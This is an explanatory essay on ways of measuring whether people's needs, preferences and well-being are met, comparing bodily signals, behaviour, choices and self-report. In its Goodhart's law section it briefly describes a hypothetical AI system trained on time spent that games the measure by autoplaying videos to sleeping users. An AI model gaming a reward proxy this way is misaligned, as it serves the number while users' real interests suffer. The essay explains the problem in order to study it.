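# Measuring whether human objectives are being met: physical signs, behaviour, revealed preference and self-report compared

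## What it means for an objective to be met, and how a measure is judged

Doctors, economists and psychologists have long tried to find out whether people are getting what they need or want. Developers of AI systems now face the same problem. They train many systems with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximize. If the system is to help people, that number has to be related to how well they are doing.

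Researchers mostly use four methods to measure whether people's objectives are being met. Those who use physical signs take a reading from the body, such as heart rate, a hormone level, a facial movement or brain activity, and infer the person's state from it. This inference depends on earlier evidence that the reading and the state are correlated.

Observed behaviour is what a person does, such as how long they stay, what they click and whether they come back. The researcher treats the act as a sign of the person's state without assuming that the person chose what is best for them. Engagement, meaning the use of a product as recorded in its logs, is a kind of observed behaviour.

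Revealed preference also starts from what people do, but it assumes that a person preferred the option they chose to the others available to them. The same tap on a phone can therefore count as observed behaviour for one researcher and revealed preference for another.

Self-report is any answer a person gives about their own state, satisfaction or wants. Examples range from pain ratings to questionnaires about life as a whole. It includes stated preference, where people say what they prefer or choose between hypothetical options.

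### Four meanings of "objective"

A person might lie in bed scrolling on their phone until late every night. A sleep recorder shows that they sleep little, and each evening they choose the phone over sleep. They enjoy the scrolling less than they expected, and in the morning they say they want to go to sleep earlier. These readings can all be accurate because they relate to different meanings of "objective".

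The recorder bears on a need, which is something whose lack harms a person, whether or not they want it or know that they lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a dispute over whether needs matter apart from the ends they serve. Brian Barry argued that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the end Y matters. That fits Mary, who needs a hat to avoid sunburn. David Wiggins answered that "need" also has a categorical sense, in which the purpose is already part of the word's meaning because the person must have the thing or come to harm. A baby needs a clean diaper in this sense, so we don't have to ask what for.

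Wiggins graded needs by how bad the harm would be if they went unmet, whether they are entrenched (nothing can readily change them) and whether something else could substitute for the thing needed. He called a need vital when the harm is grave, the need entrenched and substitutes scarce. Sleep looks like a clear case. But an observer who knows that people need sleep in general still knows little about whether a particular person needs it tonight. Someone who has been awake for twenty-four hours has an unmet need for sleep, while someone who has just woken from a good night does not. Philosophers call the general need "dispositional" and the present, unmet need "occurrent".

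A measure of need has to detect a present shortfall, which requires a threshold as well as a reading. Greenberg (2022), in *What Are All the Things That Humans Need?*, estimates very roughly that people need 28 to 56 hours of sleep a week, depending on the person. Five hours a night comes to 35 hours, which on that estimate is enough for some people and far too little for others. Waiting for harm to appear would miss some shortfalls. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, argues that people also need whatever reduces danger, so a tired driver who never crashes still needed the sleep.

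Choosing the phone is evidence about a preference, a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists and psychologists use "decision utility" for the value an option has in a person's choices, and "experienced utility" for how good or bad the experience feels, moment by moment. The sleeper's phone has high decision utility at midnight but disappointing experienced utility at 12:30.

The morning remark expresses a preference too, this time in words, but it usually also reflects a considered judgement about whether the person's life, or some part of it, is going well. Someone can feel fine and judge that their life is going badly, or feel wretched and still stand by how they live.

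### Which of the four matters

Which of these readings should count most depends on what well-being is. Philosophers define it as what is good for a person for their own sake. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, or good and bad feeling more broadly, so for them a measure should track experience. They would weigh the mild pleasure of the scrolling against how the next day feels.

Desire-satisfaction theorists make preferences the target, so they must say which preferences count. The sleeper wants the phone at night but in the morning wants to be someone who puts it down. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, raise two further difficulties. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. The sleeper, who keeps expecting more enjoyment than the phone delivers, may be an example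 of the second. A common response, still disputed, is to count only the preferences a person would have if well informed. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, holds that even informed and rational preferences do not constitute well-being, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that they can.

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Needs fit most naturally into this kind of theory, though the lists also include goods beyond need, such as friendship and creativity. A list can conflict with what people value. In an example from James Griffin, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment serves their health, which is a need, while the library serves only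 an informed desire. Yet it seems odd to say that anyone has a duty to supply the equipment if the scholars care more about the library.

Considered judgement does not fit neatly into any of these three theories. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) treats satisfaction with one's life as a separate approach, and describes people who have one kind of well-being without another. A sitcom enthusiast might feel good nearly all the time but have few friends and no achievements. A self-flagellating monk might be completely satisfied with a painful life. Calling either of them well off means favouring one approach over another.

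### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks its intended target. For a thermometer, a laboratory can check the reading against a better thermometer. Nobody has a better instrument for happiness to check a questionnaire against, so psychologists rely on construct validation, which Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, reconstruct as three conditions:

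1. A plausible theory of the thing being measured has inspired the measure.
2. People's answers behave as if they track that thing. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for clusters of questions whose answers rise and fall together.
3. Scores vary in step with whatever else researchers know about the thing, correlating with what they should and failing to correlate with what they should not.

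The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-question form from 1985, illustrates how a measure is judged. One factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers, which its developers took as evidence that all five questions measured one thing. They then compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from a long interview and found a correlation of 0.43, which means that the two sets of scores share about 18% of their variance (0.43 squared). Alexandrova and Haybron call this correlation adequate by the standards of the discipline. The interview ratings concerned how active people had stayed and how far they directed their own learning, and we need a theory to justify expecting satisfaction to go with either.

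Alexandrova and Haybron accept the method in principle. Philosophers describe the measurement of temperature in a similar way, with the concept and the instrument each used to correct the other over time. But Alexandrova and Haybron object that in practice researchers do too little theoretical work, and that the third condition is then too loose to exclude bad measures, since almost everything in this field correlates with almost everything else.

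Their main example is a global survey in which questions about life as a whole and questions about recent feelings give different results. Answers about life as a whole correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while reports of feelings correlate more strongly with having friends to count on, being treated with respect and choosing how to spend one's time. Some researchers have preferred the life questions because the answers respond more to circumstances such as income and good governance. But if hedonism is true, the weaker response of feelings to income may be a fact about well-being rather than a fault in the measure. Further correlations cannot settle the matter, because someone first has to say which correlations a good measure should have. Likewise, a researcher whose phone log and morning questionnaire conflict about the sleeper cannot call either one invalid until she has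 said whether she wants to measure the person's choices or their judgement.

Alexandrova and Haybron therefore propose a fourth condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect what is important about the thing it measures. They admit that philosophers disagree about what is important. They illustrate the problem with two popular questionnaires but do not try to establish how common it is. *Is Well-being a Number?* makes the broader charge that, in practice, researchers test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or readily observable behaviour.

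Hausman and McPherson suggest that economists can stay close to neutral about the target by treating preferences as good, if fallible, evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists of. Sarch (2015) replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or the best available. That seems right, and showing it means comparing preferences with well-being as assessed in some other way, which raises the question of the target again.

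### Reliability and the other tests

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. Margolis and colleagues asked 252 people to list the six most important things they wanted in life and to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they were fulfilling each. Two weeks later 188 of them answered again, and their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the first set. Answers to a single question about how satisfied they were with that fulfilment correlated at 0.75. Measurement error, and probably some real change, kept both correlations below 1.

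Reliability matters for validity because noise hides agreement. Two noisy measures of the very same thing will correlate at less than 1, and researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

In that study, fulfilment and satisfaction correlated at 0.77. Correcting for unreliability, with the retest figures as reliabilities, gives 0.77 / √(0.78 × 0.75), or about 1, which is what we would expect if the two questions measured the same thing. Some of that agreement comes from the layout, because the satisfaction question appeared directly below the fulfilment ratings, with an instruction to look back at them. When the team later compared all five types of well-being in three larger samples, the correlations were high but generally stayed below 1 even after correction. So for most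 people the targets move together, and a measure of one is a partial guide to the others.

High reliability does not show that a measure is valid. A phone can log minutes of use almost perfectly, whether the person loved those minutes or regretted them.

Another test of a measure is whether the same reading means the same thing for two people. Choices look promising because anyone can observe them. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, examines the best attempt to build a comparison between people from choices alone, the zero-one rule. The rule assigns each person's most preferred outcome the value 1 and their least preferred the value 0. The value of any outcome G in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having G for certain and a gamble with probability p of their most preferred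 outcome and 1 − p of their least preferred.

The rule works within one life if the person's choices over gambles are consistent and aim at the highest expected well-being. If p is 0.8, the step from G up to the best outcome is worth a quarter of the step from the worst up to G, since (1 − p)/p = 0.25. Between lives, the rule implies that two people who both have their most preferred outcome are equally well off, even if one is depressed and the other happy. An observer can deny this only by appealing to their mental states, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because two people may use the same scale differently.

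Coverage is the range of objectives a method can detect. A sleep recorder cannot detect a wish, and people cannot report a need they are unaware of. There can also be gaps within a single method. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that a widely used mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, asks people whether they feel "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety, because its developers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The developers kept the words that carried distinct statistical information, regardless of how much those feelings contribute to a good life.

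Cost and delay have a large effect on which measures people use. A company can record a click almost instantly and at almost no cost, while the damage from years of too little sleep may take years to show. Anyone who needs millions of readings this week will tend to use clicks, even if the slower evidence is better.

The last test is resistance to manipulation, which is how hard it is to change a measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure. Respondents can adjust their answers to look good, so well-being researchers often add a scale of socially desirable responding. A company can redesign an app so that people tap more often without liking it any more than before.

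### Goodhart's law

Manipulating a measure does not require an intent to deceive. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once the measure becomes the target.

A score that correlates with well-being at 0.43, the figure from the Illinois interviews, can be good enough for comparing two large groups, because errors unrelated to group membership largely cancel out. If someone uses the score to pick outcomes, and score and well-being follow a joint normal distribution, an outcome three standard deviations above average on the score will on average be about 1.3 above average on well-being (0.43 × 3). Choosing by the score therefore still helps, but the score exaggerates the gain, because picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors.

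Training an AI system to increase a measure can weaken the measure's correlation with the goal more than selecting from a fixed pool does, because the system can bring about outcomes that nobody had sampled when researchers calculated that correlation. Suppose that among users of an app, those who enjoy it more also spend more time on it. A system trained to increase time may learn to start the next video before the last one ends. Time spent then rises, even for users who have fallen asleep, and no longer tracks enjoyment, which may even fall. The original study could still have been sound about the people in it. A measure used as a training target has to keep tracking the goal across whatever outcomes the system can produce, and a correlation among existing users is weak evidence that it will.

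## Physical signs: bodies, faces and brains

### Needs with a set point

Physical signs are most dependable as evidence of needs that the body regulates. The body keeps its core temperature near 37°C and holds the sugar, oxygen and water in the blood within narrow ranges. Physiologists call the value the body maintains for each of these its set point. When a level drifts from its set point, the body restores it by sweating or shivering, releasing hormones, or making the person hungry or thirsty.

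Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts on motivation, describes thirst as the error signal in a control system, like the gap between a thermostat's setting and the room's temperature. The controlled quantity would be blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, with a target of 280 to 295 mOsm/kg. The control theorist William Powers proposed testing such a guess by disturbing the quantity and seeing whether the person acts to cancel the disturbance. If salty food raises the concentration and people drink until it falls, the guess passes the test.

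A reading well outside the healthy range is evidence of a need because harm follows if it stays there. Brain cells start to die within minutes without oxygen, whatever the person feels. A feeling such as thirst is only one of the body's ways of correcting a shortfall, and it can fail while the shortfall remains. Thirst weakens with age, so some older people become dehydrated without wanting a drink. At high altitude, a pilot can lose the ability to think clearly without feeling breathless, because the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide rather than to low oxygen.

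Doctors who treat diabetes have turned this reasoning into thresholds. The American Diabetes Association defines level 1 hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) as a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) but no lower than 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). At around 70, the body of a person without diabetes starts releasing hormones to raise glucose. Level 2 begins below 54, where the brain runs short of fuel and the patient needs sugar at once. Level 3 is any episode, whatever the glucose reading, in which the patient is so confused or unwell that someone else has to help. Most people shake, sweat and feel hungry before they reach that state, but repeated episodes blunt these warnings, and some patients drop below 54 feeling normal. They still need sugar, and a glucose sensor under the skin can sound an alarm.

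Even an accurate reading needs interpretation. A temperature of 39.5°C in someone with an infection usually means that the body has raised its own set point, which is why the patient shivers. In a labourer with heatstroke, the same reading means that the body has lost control of its temperature and needs urgent cooling. A treatment can also change the reading without meeting the need, as when paracetamol lowers a fever but does not treat the infection.

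Sleep fits the pattern less neatly, since doctors have no blood test for how short of sleep a person is. The brain does compensate for a long time awake with deeper sleep, in which the slow waves in its electrical activity are larger. But people who sleep too little for weeks get used to feeling tired while their reaction times keep getting worse. The person who scrolls until late every night may feel no worse this month than last. A wrist recorder can estimate how long they sleep, but its estimate sometimes differs from what they would report.

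People seem to have no drive to meet some of their needs. As far as anyone knows, sailors with scurvy did not crave lemons, and Slime Mold Time Mold concluded that people have no drive to seek out vitamin C. Almost any normal diet supplied enough of it, so there was little selection pressure for such a drive. Iodine may be a similar case, though the evidence is thin. A blood test can now detect a lack of vitamin C, but only because somebody first worked out that the substance matters. Before that, a ship's doctor could see the bleeding gums but did not know what to measure.

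### Heart rate, skin conductance and cortisol

Feelings have no safe range of this kind. A heart rate of 95 beats per minute is harmless in itself and could come from fear, delight or climbing stairs.

Chest electrodes or the light sensor in a watch can pick up each heartbeat. Researchers record skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes on the fingers or palm. The current flows more easily when the sweat glands are active. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, lungs and sweat glands without deliberate effort, influences both signals. Researchers use them to infer how aroused a person is and sometimes, more ambitiously, which emotion the person is having.

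Identifying an emotion from bodily signs requires each emotion to have its own bodily pattern. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, call this the fingerprint hypothesis. They favour a rival view, that the body prepares for whatever action the situation demands. On this view, shouting in anger and freezing in anger should look different in the body. To test the two views, they pooled 739 effect sizes from about 200 laboratory studies of 8,443 adults, published between 1950 and 2013. Experimenters in these studies provoked an emotion, for instance with a film, a memory or harassment during a task, and compared each bodily reading with a resting baseline.

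The table gives the average change from baseline for three of the measures, in standard deviations.

| Condition | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | Systolic blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The body clearly responds to emotion. Skin conductance responses rose by about half a standard deviation in all five emotions and much less in the neutral condition. But they rose about as much in happiness as in anger, so a rise suggests that something stirred the person, but not whether they welcomed it. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* repeats a common view that skin conductance goes with arousal and heart rate with whether the emotion is pleasant. The averages fit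 the claim about skin conductance but give little support to the claim about heart rate, because heart rate rose by almost the same amount in happiness and in sadness.

Studies of the same emotion also disagreed with one another. Siegel and colleagues had enough data to interpret the average for 35 combinations of emotion and measure. In 16 of these, at least 30% of the variation in results came from something other than sampling error. The makeup of the sample, the way of provoking the emotion and the quality of the recording each explained no more than about 5% of the variance. The true changes may also be smaller than the table suggests, because journals favour positive results. If that bias were severe, the average effect for sadness would fall from 0.30 to 0.14.

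A pattern across many measures might still identify an emotion when no single measure can. The team therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. The classifier was right 31.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six categories, so it seems to have detected some pattern. It may not have detected much, because anger made up 76 of the 247 emotion conditions in the database, and a program that always answered "anger" would have been right about 31% of the time on that mix.

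The test was rough. Each case was the average for a group of people, and more than half of the values were missing, so the team filled them in with the type of algorithm used to predict film ratings. The meta-analysis cannot rule out that a device trained on one person's patterns over several months would do better.

*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* is more hopeful about what a watch could do (PPG, or photoplethysmography, is the light-sensor method). It cites Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which found that anger usually raised heart rate and reduced the variation between heartbeats. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig counted the most common result without giving larger studies more weight, but their own review agrees that heart rate rises in anger. Heart rate also rises in fear, however, so a watch couldn't tell the two apart by heart rate alone.

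Cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress, responds more slowly. Researchers measure it in saliva, blood, urine or hair. In saliva it peaks roughly 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins, while a few centimetres of hair give a rough record of the past few months. Cortisol indicates stress most reliably in one laboratory situation, in which people perform a hard task in front of others who judge them. In daily life it also rises after waking, so a single sample is nearly useless without the time of day. Hard exercise raises it too, and many people who feel stressed show no rise.

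### From sign to state

In most of these experiments, the researcher creates a state and then looks for a physical sign of it. Someone using a watch or a camera has to infer the state from the sign, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Its reliability depends on how often the sign occurs without the state and on how common the state is.

Suppose that a stress detector is right 80% of the time, on stressed and on calm moments alike, and that its wearer is stressed in 10% of moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are stressful, and the detector catches 80 of them. The other 900 are calm, and it wrongly sounds an alarm in 180. Only 80 of its 260 alarms are correct, or about 31%:

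P(stressed | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

In a laboratory where half of the moments are stressful by design, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A developer who quotes that figure may be honest and still mislead the person who buys the watch. For 90% of alarms to be correct on the wearer's ordinary day, the detector would have to catch as much stress as before and be right on 99% of calm moments.

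The errors matter less to someone who only wants to know how stressful the day was overall. The detector sounds an alarm in 26% of moments. Anyone who knows its error rates can estimate the true share of stressful moments by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, or 10%. But this assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 20%. If nurses climb more stairs than office workers, and climbing stairs sets off false alarms, nurses could appear more stressed even if they aren't.

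### Faces

Trained coders or software can fairly easily record a facial movement as a set of "action units", each of which describes a small movement such as raising the inner eyebrows. Inferring an emotion from the action units is much harder.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that people reveal each of six emotions with a particular facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They drew on studies of adults in industrialised countries and in small remote societies, of infants and children, and of people born blind. They asked how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, how rarely they make it at other times, and whether the answers hold across situations and cultures.

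People made the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but they also expressed each emotion in many other ways. They made the same faces during other emotions or during none, as when someone scowls in concentration. The reviewers concluded that none of these faces is good enough evidence to diagnose an emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett has told journalists that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. If so, a camera that detects scowls would miss most anger, in addition to raising false alarms when people scowl for other reasons.

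In the same review, observers' judgements of other people's faces also depended heavily on context. Software trained on pictures labelled by human observers therefore learns what observers think a face means, which may differ from what the person in the picture felt.

In a critical commentary published with Barrett's review, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and her co-authors say that most scientists still regard facial expressions as meaningful. They do not defend a one-to-one match between expressions and emotions, and they want researchers to also record the voice, the head and the rest of the body to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

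*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives this position some support. The researchers used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. So faces carry more information about feelings than six categories would capture. This is compatible with Barrett's conclusion, because a link that shows up across tens of thousands of videos can still be too weak to establish what one person felt on one occasion.

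Much of the older evidence comes from people who were posing. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise went with fairly consistent and distinctive faces. This is notable because actors might be expected to exaggerate the stereotypes, though their expressions were still posed. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three separate matters: how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the feeling behind them, and how others react to the look of a face regardless of the feeling, as when someone reacts warmly to a fake smile. For measuring whether a person's objectives are being met, only the link between the face and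 the feeling matters, and posed pictures provide the least evidence about that link.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) describes companies that were nonetheless trying out software to track job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and her co-authors accepted that such software might detect facial movements, but denied that it detects their psychological meaning.

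### The European ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban covers only inference from biometric data, such as facial movements, voice and heart rate, so it does not apply to software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of an email.

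The Act's preamble gives scientific doubts as one reason for the ban. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so differently at different times. It lists the main shortcomings of these systems as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied similar standards to the face. The preamble also mentions discrimination and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. A much better detector would weaken the scientific case for the ban, but employees might have even more reason to object to a boss who could read their feelings accurately.

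The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so this rule still allows a camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep or a system designed to recognise pain.

### Brains

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Researchers long hoped to find a distinct brain region for each emotion, such as the amygdala for fear and the insula for disgust. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* reviews more than 200 imaging papers and reports that no region responds both consistently and specifically to a single emotion. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes the amygdala and insula as involved in fear and disgust but neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Inferring fear from an active amygdala is therefore a poor reverse inference.

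Both teams instead used classifiers to look for patterns spread across many regions. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* raises a problem with this method. Researchers usually choose the emotion categories in advance, then pick films or stories that bring out the clearest and most typical cases of each. A classifier that separates those cases may do worse on everyday mixed feelings. Algorithms that group the data without labels provide a check. When Siegel and colleagues tried this on their bodily data, the groups had almost no relation to the emotion categories.

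Pain has produced a better result. Doctors normally measure it by asking the patient, or by scoring behaviour such as grimacing when the patient cannot answer. Wager and colleagues, in *fMRI-based Neurologic Signature of Pain* (2013), looked for a measure in the brain, in four experiments with 114 people in total. They applied heat to healthy volunteers and used machine learning to find the pattern of brain activity that best predicted how much pain each person reported. The result is a fixed set of weights, one for each small volume of the brain. To score a new scan, a researcher multiplies the activity in each volume by its weight and adds up the products:

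score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Because the weights stay the same, the team could test the signature on people whose scans were not used to create it. In a new sample, it separated painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity (the share of painful cases it caught) and 93% specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly identified). According to Diagnostic Imaging, it could also distinguish two painful temperatures one degree Celsius apart with 90 to 100% accuracy, but not two temperatures that were warm but not painful. 2 Minute Medicine's *Functional MRI map for physical pain identified* (2013) adds that the response shrank as the dose of remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, increased.

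The hardest test used people who had recently gone through a break-up and were looking at a picture of the ex-partner who had rejected them. Earlier studies had found that this kind of social pain activates many of the same brain regions as physical pain. CU Boulder (2013), Wager's university, announced that the signature was absent in these people, but the figures in the paper are less clear-cut. With a single cut-off score for everyone, the signature separated physical from social pain with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity, so it misclassified about a quarter of the social-pain cases as physical pain. It was right 95% of the time when the task was to say which of two scans from the same person showed more physical pain. That task is easier than judging a stranger from one scan, which is what a doctor with a new patient usually has to do.

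Later studies have mostly supported the signature's specificity. It responds little when people watch someone else in pain or look at upsetting pictures. However, placebo treatments reduce people's reported pain much more than they reduce the signature. Placebos may change only what people say, or they may act on brain processes that the signature leaves out and so change how much the heat hurts. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, and if it is correct, the signature tracks the body's response to a harmful stimulus better than it tracks suffering.

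Wager and colleagues limited their claim to heat pain in healthy people and left clinical pain for future work. They also fitted the signature to people's own ratings, so the evidence that it measures pain comes from self-report. It might still be more accurate than one careless rating, just as an average is more accurate than a single reading. But it doesn't give a doctor good grounds to overrule what a patient says about chronic back pain, because the ratings used to build it came from healthy volunteers who had heat applied to their arms.

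### Objectives with no known bodily sign

A bodily reading can only respond to things that have affected the body. If a man promises a dying friend that he will look after her garden, no scan of her could show whether he keeps the promise. Bodily readings also miss anything else a person cares about but never learns of, such as a colleague's lie about them that is never exposed. A hedonist would reply that this omission doesn't matter, since the lie never affected the person's experience, but on a desire-satisfaction theory the measure has missed something important.

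Fairness is a little different, because people often do react to unfair treatment. A woman who discovers she earns less than a colleague for the same work may well sweat and scowl. But so may a man who resents losing an unfair advantage, and their readings could be identical. We would have to compare the salaries and the work to find out which of them has a just complaint.

No one has found a bodily sign that a life is meaningful. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child has a raised heart rate and too little sleep, but may consider it one of the most worthwhile things they have ever done.

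## Observed behaviour: time, effort, clicks and movement

Some states that leave no clear mark on the body still change what people do. People in pain guard the sore area, and depressed people often move less and sleep at odd hours. Researchers who rely on observed behaviour treat such acts as symptoms and infer their cause, as a doctor might from a limp. The reliability of that inference depends on how well the researchers know what else could have caused the behaviour.

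Observed behaviour can be evidence even when the person didn't choose it, whereas revealed preference requires a choice. A newborn doesn't choose to scream, but the scream is still evidence of pain because pain often makes newborns scream, though hunger does too.

### People who cannot speak

A patient with a breathing tube can't tell a nurse how much something hurts and may be barely conscious. Céline Gélinas and her colleagues developed the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) for such patients in 2006. A nurse watches the patient and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four behaviours.

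| Behaviour | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Relaxed | Tense, brow lowered | Grimacing, eyes tightly shut |
| Body movements | Lies still or moves normally | Moves cautiously or touches the sore place | Thrashes, pulls at tubes or tries to get out of bed |
| Muscle tension, when the nurse bends the patient's arm | No resistance | Some resistance | Strong resistance |
| Breathing with the ventilator | Tolerates it | Coughs but tolerates it | Fights it |

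For patients without a tube, the nurse scores the voice instead of the breathing, from silence or normal speech up to sobbing. The total runs from 0 to 8, and researchers usually count 3 or more as pain.

In *Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool* (Marques, Araújo and colleagues, 2022), two trained nurses independently scored 110 ventilated patients in Lisbon at rest, while staff turned them or suctioned their airways, and again 20 minutes later. Scores rose during the procedure, as they should if the scale detects pain. Agreement between the nurses was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was at least 0.93 at rest but only 0.39 to 0.60 during the procedure, when a nurse most needs the score. Two nurses in *Validity and reliability of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT)*,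 a study of critically ill children, agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.89 for the total score.

Accuracy is harder to establish. Marques and colleagues report that the CPOT detected pain in 71% of patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those who didn't. Their abstract names self-reported pain as the standard, but their methods section describes a comparison with the Behavioural Pain Scale, another checklist that covers the face, the limbs and tolerance of the ventilator. Two checklists with such similar items would agree to some extent even if both were poor measures of pain. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* gives a sensitivity of 67 to 93% and a specificity of 46 to 90% across studies of adults. At a specificity of 46%, a nurse would wrongly record pain in 54% of the patients who have none.

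For young children, many hospitals use the FLACC scale, which gives up to two points each for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability (how easily someone can comfort the child). *Pain assessment in non-verbal children with neurocognitive impairment* describes it as a measure of both pain and psychological distress. In *Oral morphine versus transmucosal diamorphine for breakthrough pain in children*, clinicians planning a British trial of painkillers remarked that staff may observe distress without knowing whether the child is in pain. The ambiguity affects treatment, because a toddler who is terrified of the doctor might score 7 out of 10 while in very little pain. At the hospital in *Pain Evaluation in the Paediatric Emergency Department*, a score of 4 calls for a painkiller, and a score of 7 for an opioid, a local painkiller or both.

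The scales can also miss pain. Nurses cannot use the CPOT on a patient who has received a paralysing drug, because that patient would score close to 0 even in agony. Some disabled children can't kick or cry out, and others have stiff or jerking legs all the time. *Detection and assessment of postoperative pain in children with cognitive impairment* reports that observers agreed acceptably on the face, crying and consolability in this group, but had low agreement on legs and activity. Some clinicians therefore write a personal version of FLACC with the parents, who know what their child does when something hurts. This probably makes the child's score more accurate, but the score is harder to compare with other children's.

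### Effort

A pain score gives little idea of how much a person would give up to get something. Animal welfare scientists measure this in animals by making them work for a resource and repeatedly increasing the effort required. In 2001 Georgia Mason and her colleagues let farmed mink push through weighted doors to reach extras such as toys, a second nest and a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the team locked the mink out of the pool, their cortisol rose about as much as when they went without food.

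Food is a useful benchmark because animals clearly need it. If an animal will push as heavy a door to reach swimming water as to reach food, a farmer can't easily dismiss swimming as a luxury. But the comparison depends on the animal's condition. A hungry mink will push harder for food than a full one, and an old or injured mink may push weakly for everything.

An effort test comes close to revealed preference because the animal has to work for what it gets and could have stayed where it was. Welfare scientists usually conclude only that the animal is strongly motivated. Strong motivation doesn't show that the animal benefits, since rats will work very hard for cocaine.

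### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, the dominant theory in neuroscience was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The field moved away from this theory only gradually over the following decades. If it were right, an animal that worked for a reward because of dopamine would also enjoy the reward. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe the experiments that changed their minds.

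The experiments used a measure of liking that required no effort from the animal. Rats lick their lips when something sweet enters their mouths and gape when it is bitter, much as human babies do. The researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all of the relevant dopamine connections, expecting this to reduce lip-licking. In some rats, 98 to 99% of the dopamine was gone from the target areas. The treated rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when an experimenter infused a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to gape at a sweet taste after training made it aversive, so the lip-licking was more than a fixed response to sugar.

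Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their lip-licking. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards a reward that can be triggered by cues such as the smell of food, but not "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward. They use the quotation marks because both processes can occur without the person being aware of them.

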